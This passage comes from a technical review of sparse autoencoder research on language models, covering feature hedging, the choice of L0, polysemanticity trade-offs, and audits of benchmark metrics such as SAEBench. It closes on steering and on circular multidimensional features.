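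A short calculation gives nearly the same mixture. If the latent's direction is animal + *t* × bird, rescaled to length one, and the offsets are zero, the squared error is *t*²/(1 + *t*²) on an animal that isn't a bird and (1 − *t*)²/(1 + *t*²) on a bird. A pure animal latent (*t* = 0) has errors of 0 and 1, while *t* = 0.24 gives errors of 0.05 and 0.55. Although other animals are four times as common as birds, the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, the minimum for any *t*. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the bird component.

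Hedging can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the second feature could also occur alone, but less often, hedging persisted under a weak L1 penalty and disappeared under a strong one. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, regardless of the penalty. The latent stayed free of the second feature regardless of the penalty only when the features were independent, in which case the decoder's offset absorbed the second feature's average.

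Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. The small inner dictionaries that reduce absorption in a Matryoshka SAE therefore increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that several benchmark scores improved when they weighted each inner dictionary's loss about three quarters as heavily as that of the next larger dictionary. One of those benchmarks was targeted probe perturbation, which Chanin later advised against using.

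Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. They gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose a mixed-in feature when a new latent takes that feature over. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

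On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was by far the worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero, even at 65,536. Very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than dictionary size did. This doesn't fit well with the emphasis of *Sparse but Wrong*, which treats low L0 as another cause of the same problem.

### What happens when L0 is too low

In synthetic data, the researcher decides which features are active and so knows the true L0, the average number of active features per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One of the five tended to be active alongside each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions.

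Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. They consider the negative case particularly harmful because so many topics in language exclude each other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

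The next model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. With L0 held at 5, the trained SAE reconstructed the data much better than the correct dictionary did, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88.

A proof explains why training prefers the mixtures. Suppose an input contains features *i* and *j*, with sizes $m_i$ and $m_j$, but L0 leaves room only for latent *i*. The correct dictionary then leaves an error of $m_j^2$. If latent *i* includes a small amount ε of feature *j*, the error becomes

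$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j.$$

On inputs where latent *i* fires and feature *j* is either absent or has its own latent active, the change adds an error proportional only to ε². For a small enough ε, this is less than the error the change removes on other inputs. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the error, and gradient training will move away from it.

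The proof covers SAEs without offsets and applies whenever some input has more than *k* active features. This can happen even when the SAE's L0 is not below the true L0. For example, if five features are each active independently on 40% of inputs, the average is two active features per input, but 32% of inputs have three or more. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum for a TopK SAE with *k* = 2, even though *k* matches the average. BatchTopK, which the experiments used, can use more latents on inputs with more active features. The correct L0 is an average only for SAE designs that let the number of active latents vary.

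These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the 50-feature model, the correct dictionary had higher reconstruction error than the trained SAE at every L0 below 11. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse on such a plot than one that mixed them, at least where L0 is too low.

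Training can also undo the errors from too high an L0 more easily than those from too low an L0. An SAE that began at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. This favours starting high when the right value is unknown.

### Two scores that need no ground truth

Nobody can compare a language model's latents with its true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom of mixing that they could measure without knowing them. The 2025 version of *Sparse but Wrong* relied on a decoder projection score, which takes five steps:

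1. Take a batch of activations and subtract the decoder's offset.
2. Project each activation onto every latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent fires.
3. Pool the projections and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value that *n* latents per activation exceed on average, with *n* near half the dictionary size.
5. Repeat this for SAEs with different L0 values and look for the lowest score.

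Half the dictionary is far more than the number of latents that should be active, so the score measures latents that should be unrelated to the input. If their directions aren't mixed with other features, they should project onto the input only weakly. A latent that has absorbed parts of many common features will project onto almost any input.

The 2026 version uses a simpler score, the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions:

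$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|,$$

where *M* is the dictionary size and $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*. Two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of 0. If each also contains 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at an L0 of 11.

Both scores are indirect. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so even an untrained SAE would get a low score. Contamination of 0.1 per latent shifts a cosine by only 0.01, which is hard to detect against that background. The second score also penalizes any overlap. If a network stores related features in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, a correct dictionary would also have overlapping latents.

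### An elbow near 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the second score with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks.

| Activations | SAE design | How average overlap changes with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, with an elbow near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Steep fall to an elbow near 200, then a long shallow stretch that contains the minimum |
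| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum around 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum around 250–300, with only a small rise afterwards |

In each case, probing worked best at about the elbow, just above the L0 values where overlap rises sharply. At high L0, probing still worked well with JumpReLU SAEs but got worse with BatchTopK SAEs, probably because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK in effect applies the same threshold to all of them.

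If these estimates are right, L0 is usually set far too low. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100, as do the settings that Google recommends for most uses of its newer Gemma 3 collection. The evidence that these values are too low is stronger than the evidence that the correct value is 200. Overlap rose steeply at low L0 in every test, but its behavior at high L0 varied by layer and design. For layer 5, choosing the L0 at the elbow instead of the actual minimum is a judgment call. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the score more for ruling out clearly wrong values than for finding an exact optimum.

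### A larger synthetic test

Fifty perpendicular features are much simpler than the representations in a language model. In *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a harder dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. About two thirds belong to 128 trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. The true L0 is 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

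They trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. None recovered the features perfectly at any L0. They scored each latent by its F1 as a detector of its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average, about 0.88, while supervised linear probes on the same activations reached 0.974. A failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the gap, since every feature in this dataset is a direction by construction.

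Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer cases but give more false alarms, as in the first-letter tests on Gemma. An L0 of 25, below the true value of 34, seemed to suit most designs. Reconstruction was again a poor guide, since SAEs based on matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. As *SynthSAEBench* packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well.

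Even on this benchmark, where the true directions are known, the correct L0 can depend on the measure used. One measure compares the decoder's directions with the true ones, and F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. In Chanin's audit of 35 SAEs trained on this dataset, the match between directions stayed high at high L0, while F1 declined past a clear optimum in most designs. Someone who wants good directions for steering a model could therefore need a different L0 from someone who wants reliable detectors, even for the same data.

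### What a single correct value assumes

Inferring from toy models that Gemma's correct L0 is about 200 requires four assumptions. Activations must be sums of fixed directions, with a definite number active at a time. A single average L0 must suit every latent. Good probing results must indicate that the latents are correct. Finally, the result must hold for dictionaries of other sizes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restrict their claim to features that are directions, so they explicitly assume the linear representation hypothesis. Whether real models have such a set of features is a separate question. Even if they do, the number of active features may not be clear-cut. In the toy models, an active feature is usually much larger than zero, but if features in a language model range continuously from strong to barely present, the true L0 depends on how weak a feature can be and still count. In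 *SynthSAEBench*, making feature strengths more variable lowered F1 for every design, because weak features became hard to distinguish from interference.

The assumption about a single average looks weaker, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso question it themselves. They plotted how strongly training activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B projected onto the decoder directions. An L0 of 10 or 2,000 gave a wide spread around zero, as expected from heavy mixing, while an L0 of 200 gave a narrow one. At 750, the spread around zero was even narrower, but a separate hump of very large projections appeared. They suspect 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

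L0 is the sum of the rates at which all the latents fire, so if each of 32,768 latents has a correct rate, those rates determine a correct L0. But an SAE can reach the same total while half of its latents fire too often and the other half too rarely. Under these assumptions, a correct L0 is necessary for correct latents but far from sufficient.

Chanin's synthetic test gives probing qualified support. When single latents had to detect features that the SAE was large enough to track, probing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones, but only 0.31 with F1. With 16 latents per probe, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.22. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalize latents for firing too often. Probing accuracy could therefore peak at a higher L0 than the one at which latents fire at the right times. Accuracy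 also saturated with 16 latents, exceeding 99% for almost every trained SAE even though some matched the true directions much better than others.

Other measurements on Gemma-2-2B point to a lower L0. In the first-letter tests described earlier, which scored latents as detectors, the best compromise was an L0 of about 100 or less throughout the network. Those tests used different SAEs and one narrow kind of concept, so they don't refute an L0 of 200. They do show that a reasonable test can favor a different L0 even when probing and decoder overlap agree. Chanin is also an author of both of those studies, the hedging study and the synthetic benchmark, so independent work would help settle the matter.

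The correct L0 depends on dictionary size, so there is one per model, layer and dictionary size rather than one per model, at least until the dictionary is large enough to hold every feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the true L0 was 7.6 instead of 11, because a dictionary that small can track only some of the features. By the same logic, an L0 of 200 applies to Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 latents, and a larger dictionary that covers more features should have a higher L0.

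In the MDL-SAE experiment on handwritten digits, wider dictionaries used fewer latents per image, the opposite of the toy model's pattern. The two results are compatible because the experiment held reconstruction error fixed and let latents become more specific, whereas widening the toy model's dictionary adds latents for features that were missing. A larger dictionary for a language model probably does some of both, so it's hard to predict whether its best L0 should rise or fall.

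### Letting the SAE choose

Some designs are meant to spare the researcher from choosing L0. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU SAEs ended up near the true L0 for a wide range of sparsity coefficients. A similar plateau in a language model would be a convenient sign that L0 was right, but they don't report one in their language model results.

They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training, by changing it slightly, measuring how decoder overlap responded, and moving toward the value that minimized overlap. The procedure worked very well on toy data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because overlap is nearly flat just above the correct L0, responds to changes in L0 only after a delay, and fluctuates during training. If the procedure overshoots and the SAE trains for a while at too low an L0, the SAE may not recover.

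Other methods choose the number of latents separately for each input. *SoftSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that learns this number together with its other parameters. The SAE uses more latents on visually or textually complex inputs, and its reconstruction is competitive with strong alternatives at the same sparsity. However, it requires more computation, and the switch from soft to hard selection of latents during training is delicate.

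Approximate Feature Activation SAEs instead use an activation's length to decide how many latents to use. If the active directions are nearly perpendicular, the activation's squared length is close to the sum of the latents' squared values, so the SAE can add latents until the two match. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this method tends to give a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical, and its loss has another coefficient that may affect the result.

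Letting L0 vary by input removes a defect of TopK, but it doesn't establish that the average L0 is right. A penalty, a budget or an assumption about geometry still has to stop the SAE from adding latents. Researchers then have to choose the strength of that constraint instead of choosing L0 directly.

### Would description length find the true L0?

Description length and the true L0 are both supposed to identify the right sparsity, so it would be useful to know whether they agree on data where the true L0 is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that MDL-SAEs can't select an L0 for a given dictionary size, because the procedure compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes the error. This objection holds for that procedure but not for the fuller code from Fel and colleagues, which can compare SAEs with different errors.

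*SynthSAEBench* would be a good benchmark for the comparison, but it measures reconstruction, feature recovery, detection and sparsity, not description length. Anthropic's "bounce" result on synthetic data came close to making this comparison, but the minimum was at the true dictionary size, not the true L0.

A calculation for one feature suggests when the L0 with the shortest description should match the true L0. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of inputs, always with size 1, and is perpendicular to the others. Reporting whether its latent is on takes 0.29 bits per input. If the SAE leaves the feature out, the feature's variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 becomes part of the error, and correcting that takes ½ log₂(0.0475/δ) bits, where δ is the tolerance. At δ = 0.001, this is 2.8 bits, so the shorter code includes the feature. Once δ exceeds about 0.032, leaving the feature out takes fewer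 bits, and the L0 with the shortest description falls below the true one.

The crossover comes at a smaller tolerance for rarer features. A feature of the same size that is active on 0.1% of inputs has a variance of only 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.001 removes any reason to include it. With a small enough tolerance, the shortest description could include every true feature. But in a real network, a tolerance that small would also require bits for detail that has no sparse structure, a problem Bricken and colleagues may have run into.

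## What interpretable latents cost in sparsity and reconstruction

Most people want each SAE latent to stand for one thing, but neither description length nor the true L0 directly measures this. Mencattini and colleagues therefore add polysemanticity as a third quantity to trade off against rate and distortion. If monosemantic latents require a higher L0 or a larger reconstruction error, choosing L0 partly means deciding how much sparsity or accuracy to give up for interpretability.

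### Adding polysemanticity to the trade-off

Measuring polysemanticity requires knowing the right answer, so Mencattini et al. assume data built from known concepts, each with its own direction. For every latent, they find the concept whose direction is closest and measure how far the match is from perfect:

$$P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(1-\max_j \cos^2(d_i, v_j)\Big).$$

Here *M* is the dictionary size, $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, and $v_j$ is the direction of concept *j*. If the concepts are perpendicular, a latent that matches one concept exactly contributes 0, an equal mixture of two contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of four contributes 0.75. The hedging latent described earlier, which combines the animal direction with about a quarter as much of the bird direction, contributes only 0.05.

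This formula uses only directions, so it can fail to detect that a latent aligned with a feature never fires when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such latents using a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. The best-matching latents never fired for two of the 22 features even in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that the toy model stores some features in opposite directions, and a squared cosine is the same for a direction and its opposite.

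The three quantities combine into one function,

$$R^*(D_0,P_0)=\min_\theta\,\{R(\theta) : D(\theta)\le D_0,\; P(\theta)\le P_0\},$$

where θ ranges over SAEs and *R* is L0. The function gives the lowest L0 that any SAE can reach with an error of at most $D_0$ and a polysemanticity of at most $P_0$. Setting $P_0$ to 1 removes the last limit and leaves the ordinary trade-off between L0 and error. Setting it to 0 allows only monosemantic SAEs, and the difference between the two is the price of monosemanticity.

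### L0 and error add up to a constant

For monosemantic SAEs, Mencattini et al. prove a simple law under strong assumptions. Concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and each is either fully present or absent. The SAE has no offsets, and each latent adds whole concepts to the reconstruction, never fractions of them. If each latent represents a different concept and fires only when that concept is present, then

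$$D + R = \text{expected number of active concepts}.$$

Every active concept adds exactly 1 to the left side, either to L0 if its latent fires or to the squared error if no latent fires for it.

Suppose that three concepts occur on 30%, 20% and 10% of inputs, so 0.6 concepts are active on average.

| Concepts that have a latent | L0 | Squared error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
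| 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 30% and 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The law doesn't determine which row is best. If a sparsity coefficient λ multiplies L0, the loss is 0.6 + (λ − 1)*R*. This is lowest when the SAE represents every concept if λ is below 1, and when it represents none if λ is above 1. An intermediate L0 is optimal only if something else, such as a small dictionary, prevents the SAE from representing every concept.

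A mixed latent can make the sum of L0 and error lower than the law predicts. Suppose that the 10% concept occurs only together with the 20% concept. One latent represents the 30% concept, and another represents the sum of the other two and fires only when both are present, which a JumpReLU threshold makes possible. L0 is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the error is 0.1 because the SAE misses the 20% concept when it occurs alone. The sum is 0.5. A monosemantic SAE with the same L0 has twice the error, 0.2, so its sum is 0.6.

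### When a mixed latent wins

Mencattini et al. work out when mixing also lowers the error of an SAE with two latents and three concepts, A, B and C. The monosemantic SAE represents B and C and leaves out A. The mixed SAE has one latent for A and B together, which fires when both are present, and one for C. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that A and B are active and C is not, and define the other terms in the same way. The mixed SAE has the lower error when

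$$p_{AB} + p_{ABC} > p_B + p_{BC}.$$

The left side is how often B occurs with A, when the mixed latent gains by reconstructing A. The right side is how often B occurs without A, when the mixed SAE fails to reconstruct B. Mixing therefore gives lower error when A is present in more than half of the cases where B is. In the example above, the 10% concept is present in exactly half of the cases where the 20% concept is, so the two SAEs have equal error and the mixed latent's only advantage is its lower L0.

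Mencattini et al. conclude that co-occurrence drives polysemanticity, whereas earlier work suggested that correlation does. The sign of the correlation depends on whether A accompanies B more often than A occurs in general, while the inequality depends on whether A accompanies B more than half the time. If all three concepts are independent and each occurs on 60% of inputs, the correlation is zero, but mixing lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.48. If A occurs on 4% of inputs and B on 10%, and A never occurs without B, the correlation is about 0.61, but mixing raises the error from 0.04 to 0.06 because most cases of B lack A.

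The conclusion depends on leaving out offsets, which most SAEs have. With an offset, the monosemantic SAE in the first example can always predict the average amount of A, which reduces its error from 0.6 to 0.24. The mixed SAE's error falls only to 0.30, so mixing no longer gives the lower error. This agrees with the hedging experiments of Chanin and colleagues, in which latents did not mix features that were independent. A rare concept can accompany another more than half the time only if they are strongly correlated, so the two accounts mostly agree for the rare features that SAEs are meant to find.

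The threshold of one half also comes from the assumptions. If a latent can include a fraction of a concept, as in the hedging experiment, it can mix concepts that coincide less often.

### Does monosemanticity always have a price?

Mencattini et al.'s most general theorem, which needs none of these assumptions, is that tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable L0 or error. The proof is short because every SAE that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so tightening the limit only removes candidates. The theorem would hold even if *P* measured something irrelevant, such as the share of latents whose first coordinate is positive. It also holds when tightening the limit raises neither L0 nor error, which Mencattini et al. acknowledge can happen for some data.

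A second theorem gives a lower bound on the extra L0, but it assumes that no monosemantic SAE within the L0 limit can match the best polysemantic one. The evidence that this assumption often holds comes from examples and experiments. Mencattini et al. trained TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, with a penalty for polysemanticity, and found that a stricter limit on *P* gave a worse trade-off between L0 and error. The 50-feature model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed a similar trade-off between monosemanticity and reconstruction when L0 was too low.

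Mencattini et al. infer that reducing polysemanticity without worsening sparsity or reconstruction requires changing the training data, not the SAE's design or optimizer. That follows only for SAEs that are already as good as possible, and trained SAEs often aren't. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, setting the dictionary size and L0 to their true values of 3,200 and 20. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

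These results also show that the correct L0 and dictionary size don't guarantee correct latents. Korznikov and colleagues then tried the four designs on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*. With an L0 of 20, the TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK 80%. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. TopK was better at both reconstruction and recovery with the same data and L0, so a change of design reduced the mixing for free. (The ranking of designs is less certain. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in *SynthSAEBench*, which used different training settings and a different matching score, but the worst match here.)

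### An audit of nine scores

The true concepts in language models are unknown, so researchers use substitute scores instead of *P*. Many of these scores come from *SAEBench*, a benchmark introduced by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and compared them on eight metrics.

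Mencattini et al. tested nine of the benchmark's scores against their theorem. They looked for pairs of SAEs in which one had a lower L0 than the other without a higher error, or a lower error without a higher L0. They expected that SAE to be more polysemantic because it meets stricter limits, and they counted a violation whenever it scored as less polysemantic. A score unrelated to polysemanticity should have a violation rate of about 0.5.

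| Score | What it tests | Violations, TopK SAEs | Violations, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description written by a language model predicts when a latent fires | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes only knowledge of biology | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.86 |
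| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from using, say, gender to predict profession | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL isolation | Whether the other facts stay the same | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over a first-letter latent's cases | 0.48 | 0.77 |
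| Splitting | How many latents share the detection of one letter | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Mencattini et al. conclude that no widely used score clearly tracks polysemanticity and that automated interpretability, the most expensive score, does worst. But the theorem doesn't support this test, because it concerns the *least polysemantic* SAE possible within each limit, while the audit compares SAEs whose training didn't reward low polysemanticity.

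In Bal's toy model, a TopK SAE that used 4 latents at a time recovered all 22 features, while one that used 13 recovered about 11% of them but had a reconstruction error 34 times smaller. The 13-latent SAE could have used the 4-latent SAE's dictionary, so the lowest achievable polysemanticity is no worse at 13 than at 4. Training produced a much worse dictionary because the loss depends only on reconstruction error.

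Even a perfectly accurate score could therefore fail the audit. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data had the same L0, and TopK had the lower error, so by the theorem's logic TopK should be more polysemantic. But its latents matched the true features better. An accurate score would rate TopK as less polysemantic, and the audit would count that as a violation.

The choice of pairs makes this worse. When SAEs differ only in L0, a higher L0 normally gives a lower error, so neither SAE matches or beats the other on both sparsity and error. The pairs in the audit must therefore mostly differ in something else, such as dictionary size or length of training. A larger dictionary usually has a lower error at the same L0, and Karvonen and colleagues found that its latents also tend to be more interpretable by the automated score. The audit would count such a pair as a violation even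 if the larger dictionary's latents really are cleaner. The rate of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence against automated interpretability, and the rate of 0.35 is equally weak evidence for sparse probing.

### How the scores move with L0 and dictionary size

The benchmark is more informative about which settings suit which tasks. The table gives the main trends from Karvonen and colleagues for Gemma-2-2B.

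| Goal | L0 that did best | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that are easy to describe | Low | Better |
| Accurate reconstruction | High | Better |
| Little absorption | High | Worse |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | Usually moderate | Little change |
| Removing a spurious correlation | Moderate | Worse, except for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Above 400 | Worse, except for Matryoshka SAEs |

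Scores on RAVEL, which tests edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with French, were also better at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes them harder to change separately. *Sparse but Wrong* similarly argues that a low L0 mixes features. But a low L0 also makes latents easier to describe, so a latent that is easy to describe may still contain several concepts.

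Several results depended on the SAE's design. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics at L0 values from 40 to 200 but often lost their advantage above 200. ReLU SAEs were generally the weakest, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting concepts with a single latent. Larger dictionaries used more computation in training because every SAE trained on the same amount of text. The harm from larger dictionaries persisted in published SAEs for Gemma 2 with up to a million latents, where absorption and scores on both tests that remove latents got worse while automated interpretability scores kept improving.

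Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They warn that combining their metrics into a single score would require arbitrary weights, so the compromise is a judgment about which metrics matter most. Some of the team explored an evaluation based on minimum description length, but it isn't among their eight metrics.

Some of the differences are also small or unreliable. Sparse probing scores varied little across designs, dictionary sizes and L0 values, so the best L0 for that test is hard to pinpoint. On Pythia-160M, the scores that rely on labelled concepts followed different patterns, perhaps because a small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. In the audit described earlier, Chanin advises against both tests that remove latents, so those rows of the table deserve the least weight.

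### Scores from nearly random directions

A high score at some L0 supports a claim about the network's features only if an SAE has to learn those features to reach that score. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it does by keeping parts of SAEs at or near their random starting values. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A second version froze the decoder directions, and a third froze the encoder directions instead. These are the results for BatchTopK.

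| Score | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Fixed random decoder | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 57% | 48% |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues don't reject SAEs themselves, but they conclude that current metrics can't be used to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

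This is a serious problem for the metrics, but "random" overstates what the experiment shows. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to where it started. Unrelated directions in this space usually have a much smaller cosine, so the latent can learn a lot about the feature without pointing straight at it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, RAVEL fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the variance explained fell from 79% to 69%. With fixed directions, RAVEL fell to 0.55, so the test does detect some learning. Even the fixed directions in the table reflected some information about the activations, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance.

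With a random decoder, the encoder can also still learn when each latent should fire, and probing and automated interpretability scores depend on that. The random encoder is a better control for those scores. Its probing score of 0.64 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got on this layer from a single coordinate of the activation, without an SAE. Guessing would score 0.5, so most of the fully trained SAE's lead over guessing doesn't come from learned latents.

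Automated interpretability looks weaker still. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, which had learned nothing. The automated scores were only slightly lower than for the trained model, but sparse probing was much worse. A latent can have a clear description because the text has a pattern, even if the network hasn't learned to use that pattern. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

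RAVEL scores are better at a high L0, but this isn't good evidence that the network has that many active features. The score of the SAE with nearly random directions also rose, from about 0.73 at an L0 of 160 to as much as 0.78 at 320, so allowing more active latents may simply make edits easier. Someone who only wants to make such edits can still use the higher L0.

### Steering and other uses

Steering pushes a model's output toward a concept by changing a latent's value, or adding its direction to the activations, during generation. If the most interpretable latents also steered best, a single setting could serve both interpretation and steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs for three language models, using five designs and L0 values from about 50 to 820. The rank correlation between the automated interpretability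 score and steering performance was 0.30. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 near 50 and indistinguishable from zero among those with an L0 of 160 or above.

The choice of latents may matter more for steering than L0 does. Wang and colleagues selected latents that strongly changed how confident the model was about its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best previous selection method, and steering performance no longer correlated with interpretability. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Their SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. They found signs that SAEs with either low or high L0 could work. They present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues, but the two results are compatible, because an SAE with a high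 L0 can contain latents that steer well even if interpretability is a poor guide to steering at that L0.

*Less is Enough* (2026) describes using SAE latents to generate more varied training data for language models. Changing the dictionary size, or raising the number of active latents from 10 to 40, improved reconstruction but had little effect on the final results.

Random variation can also hide an optimum. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. The dictionary with the best reconstruction scored 53.5% on a steering test. The best dictionary for steering had nearly three times as much unexplained variance, and only 10.5% of its latents ever fired. Three SAEs with the same dictionary size and L0, differing only in random seed, scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A researcher who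 trained one SAE per setting could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of L0.

The best setting therefore depends on the purpose. A low L0 and a large dictionary suit someone who wants to read latents, while someone editing individual facts may need an L0 several times higher. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the conflict over dictionary size but don't remove the one over L0. If a laboratory doesn't know how people will use its SAEs, releasing them at several L0 values, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma 3, makes more sense than looking for a single best one.

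## When a feature needs more than one direction

L0 can equal the number of features present only if each feature lies along a single direction, and some features don't. A network that represents the days of the week as a circle needs at least two dimensions for them, so it is unclear how many latents "Tuesday" should activate.

### Circles and curves inside networks

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. A feature whose values lie on a circle is irreducible, because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values.

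Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Days, months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in order, in GPT-2 small. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

The larger models also use their circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has circles but got only 8 of 49 such questions right, so finding a circle doesn't by itself show that a network computes with it.

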